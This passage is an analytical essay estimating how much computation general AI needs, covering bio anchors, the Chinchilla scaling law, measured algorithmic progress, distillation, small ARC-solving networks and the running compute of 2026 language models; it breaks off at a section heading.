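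*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) sides with Yudkowsky. Rough estimates often work because errors partly cancel. If five numbers are each off by a factor of two, their product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one of the numbers has no connection to the truth, neither does the product. The essay cites the nematodes as a sign of this, since the computation in their nervous systems had no bearing on how humans evolved. Averaging a meaningless number with others does not improve the result, even if its errors happen to balance another anchor's.

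The nematode objection is a good one against the evolution anchor, but the medium-horizon anchor doesn't depend on nematodes. Its weak point is the horizon length, H, which is how much experience a model needs for each piece of feedback in training. H is not the same as the length of the tasks the model can do afterwards, so the fact that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds doesn't refute the short-horizon anchor, although Astral Codex Ten treats it as a refutation. Models that learned mainly by predicting the next token can now complete some tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests that short-horizon training can prepare models for longer tasks than Cotra assumed.

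### A scaling law and its predictions

Researchers can also leave biology aside and extrapolate from the models themselves. The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models in 2022 and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the average error in predicting the next token, measured in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm. The first term is the error even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms shrink as N and D increase.

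DeepMind tested the law with a model called Chinchilla. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had learned from 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so the training compute was similar, between 5 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.0521 + 0.2512 = 1.993

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.937

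so the smaller model should predict text better. It did, and it also beat Gopher by about seven percentage points on a broad set of exam questions.

Training a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters on ten times its data would take a hundred times the computation, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the amounts used for GPT-4 and Grok 4. By the same formula, L would fall to 1.81, and the avoidable part of the error would roughly halve, from 0.247 to 0.124.

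The result also changed how much data Cotra's calculation implies a model would need. She had assumed that the data needed grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, based partly on an earlier scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with her 3 × 10^14 parameters would then need 6 × 10^15 tokens. One reader of her update cited an estimate of 3.2 × 10^12 tokens of publicly available text, about 2,000 times less. That estimate leaves out sources such as video transcripts and private messages.

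Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so such a model would need

6 × (3 × 10^14) × (6 × 10^15) ≈ 10^31 FLOP

This happens to match her short-horizon median. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would need about six years to get from Grok 4's training compute to 10^31 FLOP, if they could find enough data.

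### From prediction error to ability

No value of L in the formula corresponds to general intelligence. In a typical case, Gopher gives the token that actually comes next a probability of about 13.6%, and Chinchilla gives it 14.4%. Nobody could have predicted from this small difference how many more exam questions Chinchilla would answer correctly. L is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens are either easy to predict or arbitrary, so a model that learned to find the decisive step in a proof might barely lower its average error. The formula also covers only the sort of text in the training data, so it doesn't show whether a model could learn an unfamiliar job.

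Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI tried to bridge this gap in 2023 with a method they called the direct approach. They asked how long a passage a model could write before a judge could tell that no human had written it. They reasoned that if a model's scientific papers were indistinguishable from those of scientists, it could probably do the work of writing them.

The avoidable error in the scaling law equals the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets about who wrote the text. For Chinchilla, this is 0.247 nats. Odds of 100 to 1 require ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so an ideal judge would need about 19 tokens to identify Chinchilla's writing at those odds.

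For a model to fool this judge for 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper, its avoidable error has to fall to 4.6 ÷ 10,000, or 0.00046 nats. If parameters and data grow in proportion from Chinchilla's level, the formula requires about 10^42 FLOP. But people are not ideal judges. If a person needs 50 times as much text to be equally sure, an avoidable error of 0.023 nats is low enough, and the requirement falls to about 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Changing one poorly known number by a factor of 50 therefore changes the answer by eleven orders of magnitude. Both totals are illustrations of the method rather than Barnett and Besiroglu's own forecast.

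The extrapolation is also very sensitive to small changes in the fitted curve, because it extends so far beyond the data. In 2024 Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues reanalysed Hoffmann's data and found a higher floor of 1.82 and steeper exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. With their numbers, the estimate for fooling an ideal judge falls from 10^42 FLOP to about 10^38.

Barnett and Besiroglu thought the method gave an upper bound, because a model might do good science without writing exactly as scientists do. That seems right for tasks that resemble the training text, but it's less clear for new problems, where a model can't rely on having seen how people responded. The method gives a definite link between error and ability, but it leaves nearly as wide a range of estimates as Cotra's anchors do.

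### Sample efficiency and the cost of learning

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes pointed out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as the engineer then uses in a year of work. Karnofsky had suggested that this ratio of training to running compute might be several hundred million for AI, apparently by extrapolating from language models. That would be about seven orders of magnitude higher than the ratio for brains.

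Most of this gap comes from the extrapolation to brain-sized models. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as running it on one. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens amount to about 3,200 years of reading at three tokens a second, so training it took about 10,000 times as much computation as running it at human speed for a year. A model with 10^14 parameters, one for each synapse in the brain, would need 2 × 10^15 tokens by Chinchilla's rule. That is 21 million years of reading, so training it would take about 60 million times as much computation as running it at that speed for a year.

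Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI forecasting, inferred from this calculation that evolution made the human brain larger than its short period of learning justifies. A brain that size would learn best over millions of years, but people die of other causes long before that. On this view, a much smaller model could match the brain by training on more data, so the computation needed to run a human brain would be a poor guide to what a machine needs.

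Byrnes thought there was probably some truth in this but doubted it was most of the explanation. He believed that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests, and that the cortex learns too differently from a language model for the same scaling law to apply. He also thought the account fitted poorly with how people's skills level off.

A reader of Cotra's update raised a different objection, arguing that total computation predicts ability fairly well for both GPT-3 and the human brain. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and a brain running at 10^14 FLOP/s has done about 10^23 FLOP by age 30. A small model trained for longer can match a large model's skill, but the large model then learns faster from new data. Learning speed matters more than initial skill for a system that must cope with unfamiliar tasks.

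Part of the disagreement is about how to count human data. People learn language from the equivalent of a few billion tokens at most, a hundredth of GPT-3's training data. But the senses take in about a million bits per second, or 10^15 bits over a billion seconds, while GPT-3's training data came to only 6 × 10^12 bits at 20 bits per token. By this count, a person gets over 150 times as much data as GPT-3 did, and human learning looks less efficient.

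The reader replied that most sensory data is repetitive and that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, still learned to write books. Another reader thought evolution should also count as training, in which case humans have had vastly more data than any model. But the genome holds only 750 megabytes, so evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge.

It is hard to compare the sample efficiency of people and programs fairly. EfficientZero learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, and some people saw this as proof of human-level sample efficiency. Cotra disagreed, because a person needs only 15 to 60 seconds to see what is going on in such a game. A reader replied that the person has already spent years watching things move and collide, while EfficientZero started with no experience. Cotra said she would be convinced if a language model performed well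 after reading only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

Byrnes expects that a machine using the brain's method could learn as efficiently as a person. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he assumed for the sake of argument that human learning relies on an undiscovered algorithm fundamentally different from neural networks. Under that assumption, Cotra's market argument fails because no company could have used the algorithm. Her argument from the data that existing models need also fails.

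Byrnes also accused her of double-counting when she multiplied the lifetime sum by 1,000. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s already estimates what a computer would need to do the brain's work. Byrnes calculated that this would take about 200 kilowatts on the chips of the time, 10,000 times the brain's power. Multiplying by another 1,000 because human technology is generally inefficient counts that inefficiency twice. He thought the correct factor was well below one, because a program could carry out the algorithm directly without imitating neurons. He gave at least a 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million.

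Byrnes is right that the comparison with other technologies is double-counted. But Cotra's factor also allowed for machines that learn less from each experience than people do, and Carlsmith's figure doesn't. Byrnes can leave out that allowance only by assuming that researchers will find the brain's algorithm. If they do, and if he is also right that one gaming card can run it at human speed, that card could train a human-level AI in about 20 years. If the work could be divided perfectly, 240 cards could do it in a month.

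### Smaller training runs and longer reasoning

Developers' recent choices have made a model's training compute less closely connected to its ability. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, but probably used less compute to train it. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* quotes the AI model Claude's summary of Epoch AI's estimates, which gives about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used only two or three times as much as GPT-4.

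Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) takes GPT-5's smaller training run as some evidence that OpenAI expected weaker returns from pretraining than from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it tries to solve problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Models trained this way can reason at length before they answer, which shifts part of the computation from training the model to running it. The smaller training run therefore doesn't show that GPT-5's abilities take less computation overall.

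Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. If the estimates are right, Grok 4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-5 for similar results, so even among contemporary models, total training compute is a poor measure of how much a given ability requires.

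Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale poorly. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets at most one bit of information about whether its answer was right. Ord estimated that a model learns a thousand to a million times less per unit of computation this way, and the gap grows with longer tasks. He also concluded from OpenAI's published charts that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from reasoning for 100 times as long. But longer reasoning requires extra computation every time someone uses the model.

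One answer is that some bits of training information are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from text is which of several equally good words a writer happened to choose, while the single bit from reinforcement learning indicates whether the model succeeded. A pretrained model that already solves a problem occasionally may need little more information to solve it reliably. Developers can also train later models on the successful solutions of earlier ones, which provides feedback on every token, as pretraining does, and spreads the computation used to find those solutions across more models.

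It also helped that developers had hardly used reinforcement learning on language models before, so large increases took little computation at first. According to the summary in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Increases of that size can't continue for long. The same summary puts reinforcement learning for GPT-5 at somewhere between a tenth and twice the computation of pretraining. At the upper end, another tenfold increase would multiply the computation for the whole training run by about seven.

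The gains so far were still large. Astral Codex Ten notes that the length of tasks models could complete began to grow faster around 2024, when longer reasoning came into use. The essay that sides with Yudkowsky treats this as the kind of change he predicted, because developers could now add computation after training as well as during it. One of its readers replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, and that reinforcement learning had produced more uneven and less general abilities than people expected. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so success there is weaker evidence about whether the same computation would produce general ability.

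## How far better algorithms have cut the computation needed

The computation used to train Grok 4 and GPT-5 reflects the methods their developers had. With better methods, a later developer can reach the same performance with less computation. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance, finding the least computation any system had used to reach it by each date, and calculating how fast that minimum fell.

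In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared how much computation it took to train different image classifiers to the same accuracy. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. Its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test pictures. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, reached that accuracy with 44 times fewer training operations than AlexNet, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made chips about 11 times more efficient.

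The 44-fold figure depends partly on how long AlexNet trained. It made 90 passes through the training pictures, but after 62 it was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy. If training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The figure of 44 may also be too low, because the count begins only when someone first reaches the chosen level and so leaves out the advance that made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown guessed that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing network, to play Go like AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times more computation than AlphaGo did.

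The rate also varies between tasks. Machine translation needed 61 times less computation after three years, and Go needed 8 times less after one. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a later estimate for computer vision, in which the computation needed falls by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5. For reaching AlexNet's level, the yearly factor was about 1.7.

These figures are for training. Hernandez and Brown had less data on the computation needed to run a trained network, but it fell at a similar rate. Five years after AlexNet, a network called ShuffleNet matched its performance with one-eighteenth of the computation per picture.

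Commercial optimisation software doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years, measured on 1,892 problems from industry and academia with the hardware held fixed. The head of one of the software companies designed the comparison, so he had a reason to make progress look fast.

### Conflicting rates for language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, using a scaling law that allowed for improvement over time. They found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a reduction by a factor of nearly 3 a year. They concluded that growth in compute had improved performance more than better algorithms had.

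Their fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result substantially, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If developers with better methods also use more computation, the fit attributes gains from better methods to computation, and the estimate is too low. If they use less, the estimate is too high.

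A second estimate had to deal with the short life of AI tests, most of which become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale by using models that had taken several tests in common. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much extra computation helps and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since within each family Meta had trained models of different sizes in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed fell each year by a factor of

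e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families imply factors of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 implies 20. Its k is lower, so computation helped less and better methods must explain more of the progress. Nobody involved could explain why that family differed. Allowing for statistical error, the estimates range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The highest estimates are for catching up, which means matching a level that another model has already reached. They come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He compared models from 2023 to 2025 on a combined index of ten tests. For each of a series of scores, he fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the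 median line, and by a factor of about 60 on an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores.

Individual lines ranged from a factor of about 2 a year to 30,000. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, and it is implausible that methods improved tenfold in that week. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone study, objected that the developers of Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew his claim that the two models drove the results.

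Shah still thought these rates were too high, because later developers are more likely to train for the tests in question and newer models often make up for less training with longer reasoning. But he agreed that a rate of 3 was too low for catching up. Scher's best guess was 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. In forecasts for September 2026, Scher expected the computation needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a recent Chinese model, to fall 20-fold in a year, and Shah expected it to fall about 13-fold.

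The estimates differ partly because the figure of 3 covers only pretraining and mostly older models, while Scher's also includes gains from later stages of training and from copying other models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a factor of about 10 a year for all of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and describes the evidence as shoddy.

The disagreement grows quickly over time. Suppose that we want to match Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that each rate holds for five years:

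| Estimate | Fall per year | Fall in five years | Training compute needed (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 243 | 2 × 10^24 | 790 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 7,800 | 6 × 10^22 | 25 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 100,000 | 5 × 10^21 | 2 years |
| Scher, median | 16 | 1 million | 5 × 10^20 | 2 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 780 million | 6 × 10^17 | 2 hours |

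The last column assumes that the card, which Byrnes also chose for his estimate, runs at its full rated speed and has enough memory. Training such a model would still need a data centre at the lowest rate, while a gaming computer could do it in an evening at the highest.

The bottom two rows are the least believable, because Scher's lines cover at most two and a half years, and several cover only a few months. A company can quickly cut the compute it needs by copying a better-run competitor, but it can't repeat that every year. Grok 4 would also be a misleading starting point, because GPT-5 matched it about a month later with perhaps a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to a 244-million-fold fall in a year.

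### Gains that depend on the size of the training run

All five rows assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at any scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without the main improvements since 2012. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but in small models the improvements tested together cut the computation needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding generous estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixtures of experts brought the total to a factor of about 76.

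The gains from different improvements also overlap. Multiplying the gains from each change on its own gives a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times more efficient than the old one.

Much of the missing gain may appear only in large training runs. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. Transformers, which replaced them, look at many words at once. To reach a low level of performance, the transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times less, and the gap kept growing with the size of the run.

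Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical training compute of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data, as in Chinchilla | 3.7 |
| Everything else | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,400 |

The first two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. In runs of only 10^16 FLOP, the decade's progress might come to a factor of 20, which is less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would provide.

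This matters for sufficiency claims because a decade of published improvements had, by 2023, done little for someone with a small computer and a lot for a company with a data centre. The measured gain also depends on which older method we compare with. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models seems to improve in efficiency by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so that comparison shows no progress over time.

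However, the extrapolation starts from networks with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI called it heroic to stretch such results by about five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also have scaled better if people had spent years tuning them, as they did with transformers. Epoch AI also noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data may explain more of the recent progress than scale does.

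### What distilled models inherit

Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation, or train it on text that a larger model has written. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters. Training DistilBERT took 3% of the computation used to train BERT.

Under Scher's method, this would count as a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But nobody could have trained DistilBERT without BERT, so training both took 103% of BERT's computation. Later developers do save computation, because they can use the larger model without training it again. That saving doesn't show that the first system to reach a given level of performance could have done so with 3% of the computation.

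The Rosetta Stone study left out models known to be distilled, because their training compute doesn't include that of the larger models they learned from. Scher kept them, arguing that in practice existing models will always help to train future ones. His choice suits estimates of how soon many groups could copy a capable system. To estimate how much computation is needed to produce general intelligence in the first place, we have to add the larger model's training compute. Outsiders often can't do this, because developers seldom disclose what they distilled.

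None of this affects estimates of running compute. If a small model can do a task, the hardware that runs it is enough for that task, however its developers produced the model. Running costs seem to have fallen more slowly than Scher's rates for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites another study by Gundlach and colleagues, which put the gain from better algorithms at a factor of about 3 a year after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

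Small models can also use more computation than their size suggests. Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better than the older Qwen2.5-72B with a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it reasoned at much greater length.

### Two tiny networks and the ARC puzzles

In 2025 two very small networks seemed to show that reasoning itself needs little computation. Both attempted Chollet's ARC puzzles, whose examples are pairs of coloured grids.

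Sapient Intelligence's Hierarchical Reasoning Model had 27 million parameters and scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the ARC-AGI test, without learning anything from text. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung then simplified the design. Her Tiny Recursive Model had about 7 million parameters in two layers, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with nearly 100,000 times as many parameters as the Tiny Recursive Model, had scored 16% on ARC-AGI-1. Much larger models have since scored far higher than both small networks.

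The Tiny Recursive Model starts with a provisional answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, then revises the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It reuses the same two layers throughout, in place of a much deeper network.

The training set-up matters more than the size. Both networks trained on the example grids of roughly a thousand puzzles and on many rotated, reflected and recoloured copies. These puzzles included the ones in the test, without their final answers. Each puzzle also had its own label, so the network could learn what to do for that label.

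The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. On puzzles the developers had never seen, it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well, so the hierarchy contributed little. Repeated revision of the answer contributed much more. When the foundation trained the network only on the puzzles in the public test, it still solved 31% of them, compared with 41% after training on the full set. Most of its skill therefore came from practice on the test puzzles' own examples. Antonio Roye-Azar and colleagues later found that the Tiny Recursive Model solved nothing if they replaced a puzzle's label with a blank or random one.

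These networks are therefore closer to a set of narrow solvers, each fitted to one puzzle, than to a system that can work out new puzzles. They fit a rule to only a few examples, which is harder than looking up a stored answer. But each new puzzle requires more training, which should count toward the computation needed to solve it.

We can estimate how much that is. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained her network on four Nvidia H100 chips for about three days. These have the same peak speed as the H800, about 10^15 FLOP/s, so at 15 to 35% of peak the training took

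4 × 10^15 × 260,000 seconds × 0.15 to 0.35 ≈ 1.5 × 10^20 to 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP

or 1.5 × 10^17 to 3.6 × 10^17 for each of a thousand puzzles. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do 3 × 10^17 FLOP in five minutes, which is a reasonable time for a person to spend on one puzzle. The match is partly luck, and a small network may use its chips less efficiently than this assumes. But having few parameters did not make the learning cheap. The results do show that a system can solve many of these puzzles without any knowledge of language, and with about a millionth of Grok 4's training compute.

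### How low the requirement could go

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance can't keep falling forever. If it fell by a factor of 6 every year, then in about 35 years matching any existing model would take less than one operation. Measurements of past progress don't show where the decline will stop.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* recounts that the AI researcher Richard Ngo cited the 44-fold result and asked how much improvement people could get out of existing hardware through better algorithms. Yudkowsky answered with his remark about the 286, a 1982 chip. He acknowledged that a human-level intelligence on a 286 might have less fine control of movement.

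The objection from live video rules out detailed human-like vision on a 286, but not a system that works through text. A 286 carried out roughly one to three million instructions a second. A 640-by-480 image has about 300,000 pixels, so processing ten images a second would leave at most one instruction per pixel. At the same rate, 100-by-100 images would leave 10 to 30 instructions per pixel. A program could also do without sight, since blind people are as intelligent as anyone else.

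Memory is a more serious obstacle. The 286 can address only 16 megabytes, and Byrnes suspected that the world is too complicated to match human abilities with so little stored knowledge. His own estimates of what a brain stores, 10 to 100 gigabytes, are 600 to 6,000 times larger. A program could store less and recompute the rest when needed, but Byrnes thought the chip was probably too slow for that. A disk would hold more, but a typical drive interface of the 1980s transferred about 0.6 megabytes a second, so reading 10 gigabytes once would take more than four hours.

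Yudkowsky's weaker claim, about a home computer from 1995, is harder to dismiss. These machines were dozens of times faster than a 286, and they turned out to be powerful enough, or nearly powerful enough, to play chess at Kasparov's level. But chess requires much less knowledge than most human work, and home computers in 1995 usually had no more memory than a 286 could address. Nobody has proved that general intelligence needs more memory than that, so the case against the claim rests on how much a competent person seems to know.

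### An undiscovered method

Byrnes expects the computation required for general intelligence to end up far above what a 286 processor provides but far below what a data centre does. In 2025 he extended his estimate from running a human-level AI to training one. He guessed that an undiscovered method could train it from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022.

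He thought that language models would never be able to found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue on their own, however much developers improved them. People can do this without help, so some algorithm for it exists. He believes the algorithm is mainly in the cortex, which has about 100 million similar repeating units. On his view, these units start out nearly random and gain their abilities through a single general learning method. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people used it to invent farming, science and computers, which their ancestors on the savannah had not needed.

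The number is a stronger claim than the argument supports. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which a gaming graphics card could do in about a year at full speed. A brain running at 10^14 FLOP/s, Byrnes's upper bound, does about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in 20 years, so the method would have to learn with about 1/25 of the computation that this estimate gives a person growing up. Byrnes relied here on his earlier discount for programs that do not have to imitate neurons.

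Byrnes also pointed out that different methods scale differently, as LSTMs and transformers did. But Gundlach and colleagues' results are poor support for his argument, which depends on a method being far better when computation is scarce. They found that the transformer's advantage was small in small training runs and grew with scale.

Readers questioned whether the cortex shows that intelligence has a simple core. One said that brains are messier than language models, so they are odd evidence for something simpler. The genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be, but 750 megabytes could hold a far more complicated design than any AI researchers have written down. Another reader noted that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well and none does much better, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Someone else answered that these alternatives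 might share a weakness because they all take the same general approach.

Others asked why, if such a method exists, nobody has found it. Byrnes conceded that sudden breakthroughs are rare when people could have made large profits from them years earlier, but he gave counterexamples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He added that a hard problem can have a short solution, as some mathematical proofs do. One reader still saw no reason to expect the discovery within five or ten years. A second reader answered that a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime, already cost only about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 five years later, so many more groups could run experiments at that scale. The second reader still thought these reasons alone should not push the chance of human-level AI within ten years above about 25%.

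The new method might also not suit existing chips. If it depended on sparse connections, as the brain does, graphics processors might run it at a small fraction of their rated speed. The overhang from the chips in today's data centres would then be much smaller than their rated speeds imply.

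## How much computation today's general-purpose models use

Byrnes's undiscovered method is a guess about the future, but the language models of 2026 show what existing methods can do with a known amount of hardware. They are better evidence about general intelligence than a chess engine. Deep Blue did only one thing, so Moravec had to assume a task fraction before its speed told him anything about the rest of intelligence. A single language model can write programs, answer questions about biology and translate a contract, all with one set of weights (its trained parameters). If a system with running compute H can do every task in a set S, then

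c(S) ≤ H

and nobody has to guess what share of the brain each task uses. We still have to infer something about the tasks outside S, but the wider S is, the less there is to infer.

For the strongest models, S is very wide. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims leading results in software engineering, cybersecurity, science, professional work, web browsing and the use of ordinary computer programs. These are a company's claims about its own product and need checking, but no company could claim such a range for a chess engine.

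### The computation for one token

OpenAI has not published Astra's size, but the French company Mistral reports that its Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any one token (Mistral, 2026). Anyone has been able to download the model's weights since late October 2026. The model is a mixture of experts, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that each step uses four of its 128 experts, plus one that is always on.

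Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so

2 × 52 billion ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token

Five tokens a second is roughly the speed at which people read. At that pace the model needs

10^11 × 5 = 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s

This is 1/2,000 of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain, and 1/20 of the bottom of his range. The gaming card in Byrnes's estimate could do the arithmetic for about 160 such conversations at once.

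The sum leaves out the computation that relates each new token to the earlier ones. This is small in a short exchange but grows with the length of the text, and Mistral Large 4 can take in a million tokens. Mistral Large 4 is also not the strongest model available. According to news.at, Mistral claims the top score among Western models with downloadable weights but concedes that Chinese ones are ahead. Astra may well use more computation per token.

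### Reasoning, repeated attempts and memory

A more serious omission is that current models seldom answer straight away. They often write thousands of tokens of reasoning that the user never sees, and a developer can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the best. Both count as running compute, since the finished system needs them to do the task. The token counts in the following table are invented, but they show how quickly the total can rise for a model of Mistral Large 4's size:

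| How the model works | Tokens per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately, at reading speed | 5 | 5 × 10^11 |
| Writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning in the 20 seconds a person might think | 500 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Makes 16 such attempts at once | 8,000 | 8 × 10^14 |

The last row is close to Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15. The abilities that impress people came from a system working as in that row, so quoting only the first row could wrongly suggest that language models need a tiny fraction of the brain's computation.

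*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested how well Astra does without the extra tokens, using 37 sets of problems on which it could not write out any reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). It still answered 89% of the questions correctly in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. On a short-answer version of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it got 55% right, while GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, got 1%. (These scores are not comparable with official ARC results, which require the whole grid.) If a puzzle takes 5,000 tokens to state, a model of Mistral Large 4's size would use 5 × 10^14 FLOP to read it and answer. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does that much computation in half a second, and people usually need minutes to solve a puzzle.

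Without written reasoning, Astra did much worse on problems that require many dependent steps. It solved 31% of sudoku problems and 15% of KenKen, a similar number puzzle. In another test, the experimenters appended a count (1, 2, 3 and so on) to competition mathematics problems. Counting to 500 raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and counting to 1,000 did no better. The count contained no information about the problem, so the benefit presumably came from the extra computation the model does for each added token. For some tasks, more computation at run time can therefore improve results even when the program stays the same.

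Repeated attempts help most when something can check the answers. If a model succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is

1 − 0.5^7 = 0.992

When a model writes several versions of a program, software can pick out the one that passes its tests, and a proof checker can do the same for proofs. Business plans have no such check, so a user given seven of them still has to choose. Repeated attempts also rarely fail independently, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will often misunderstand it again.

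At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4 also needs 1.05 terabytes of memory, enough to fill 44 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. That much memory is 10 to 100 times what Byrnes thought a person's knowledge requires, but a hundredth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

Because the idle experts still take up memory, the smallest machine that can hold the model is far faster than one conversation needs. According to news.at, all the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight graphics processors. Eight chips as fast as the H800 would peak at about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, enough arithmetic for about 15,000 conversations at reading speed. Real machines would manage fewer, but all the conversations can share one stored set of weights. So anyone with the hardware for one copy of such a model can run many at once, unless each copy reasons at length.

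### The length of tasks that models can finish

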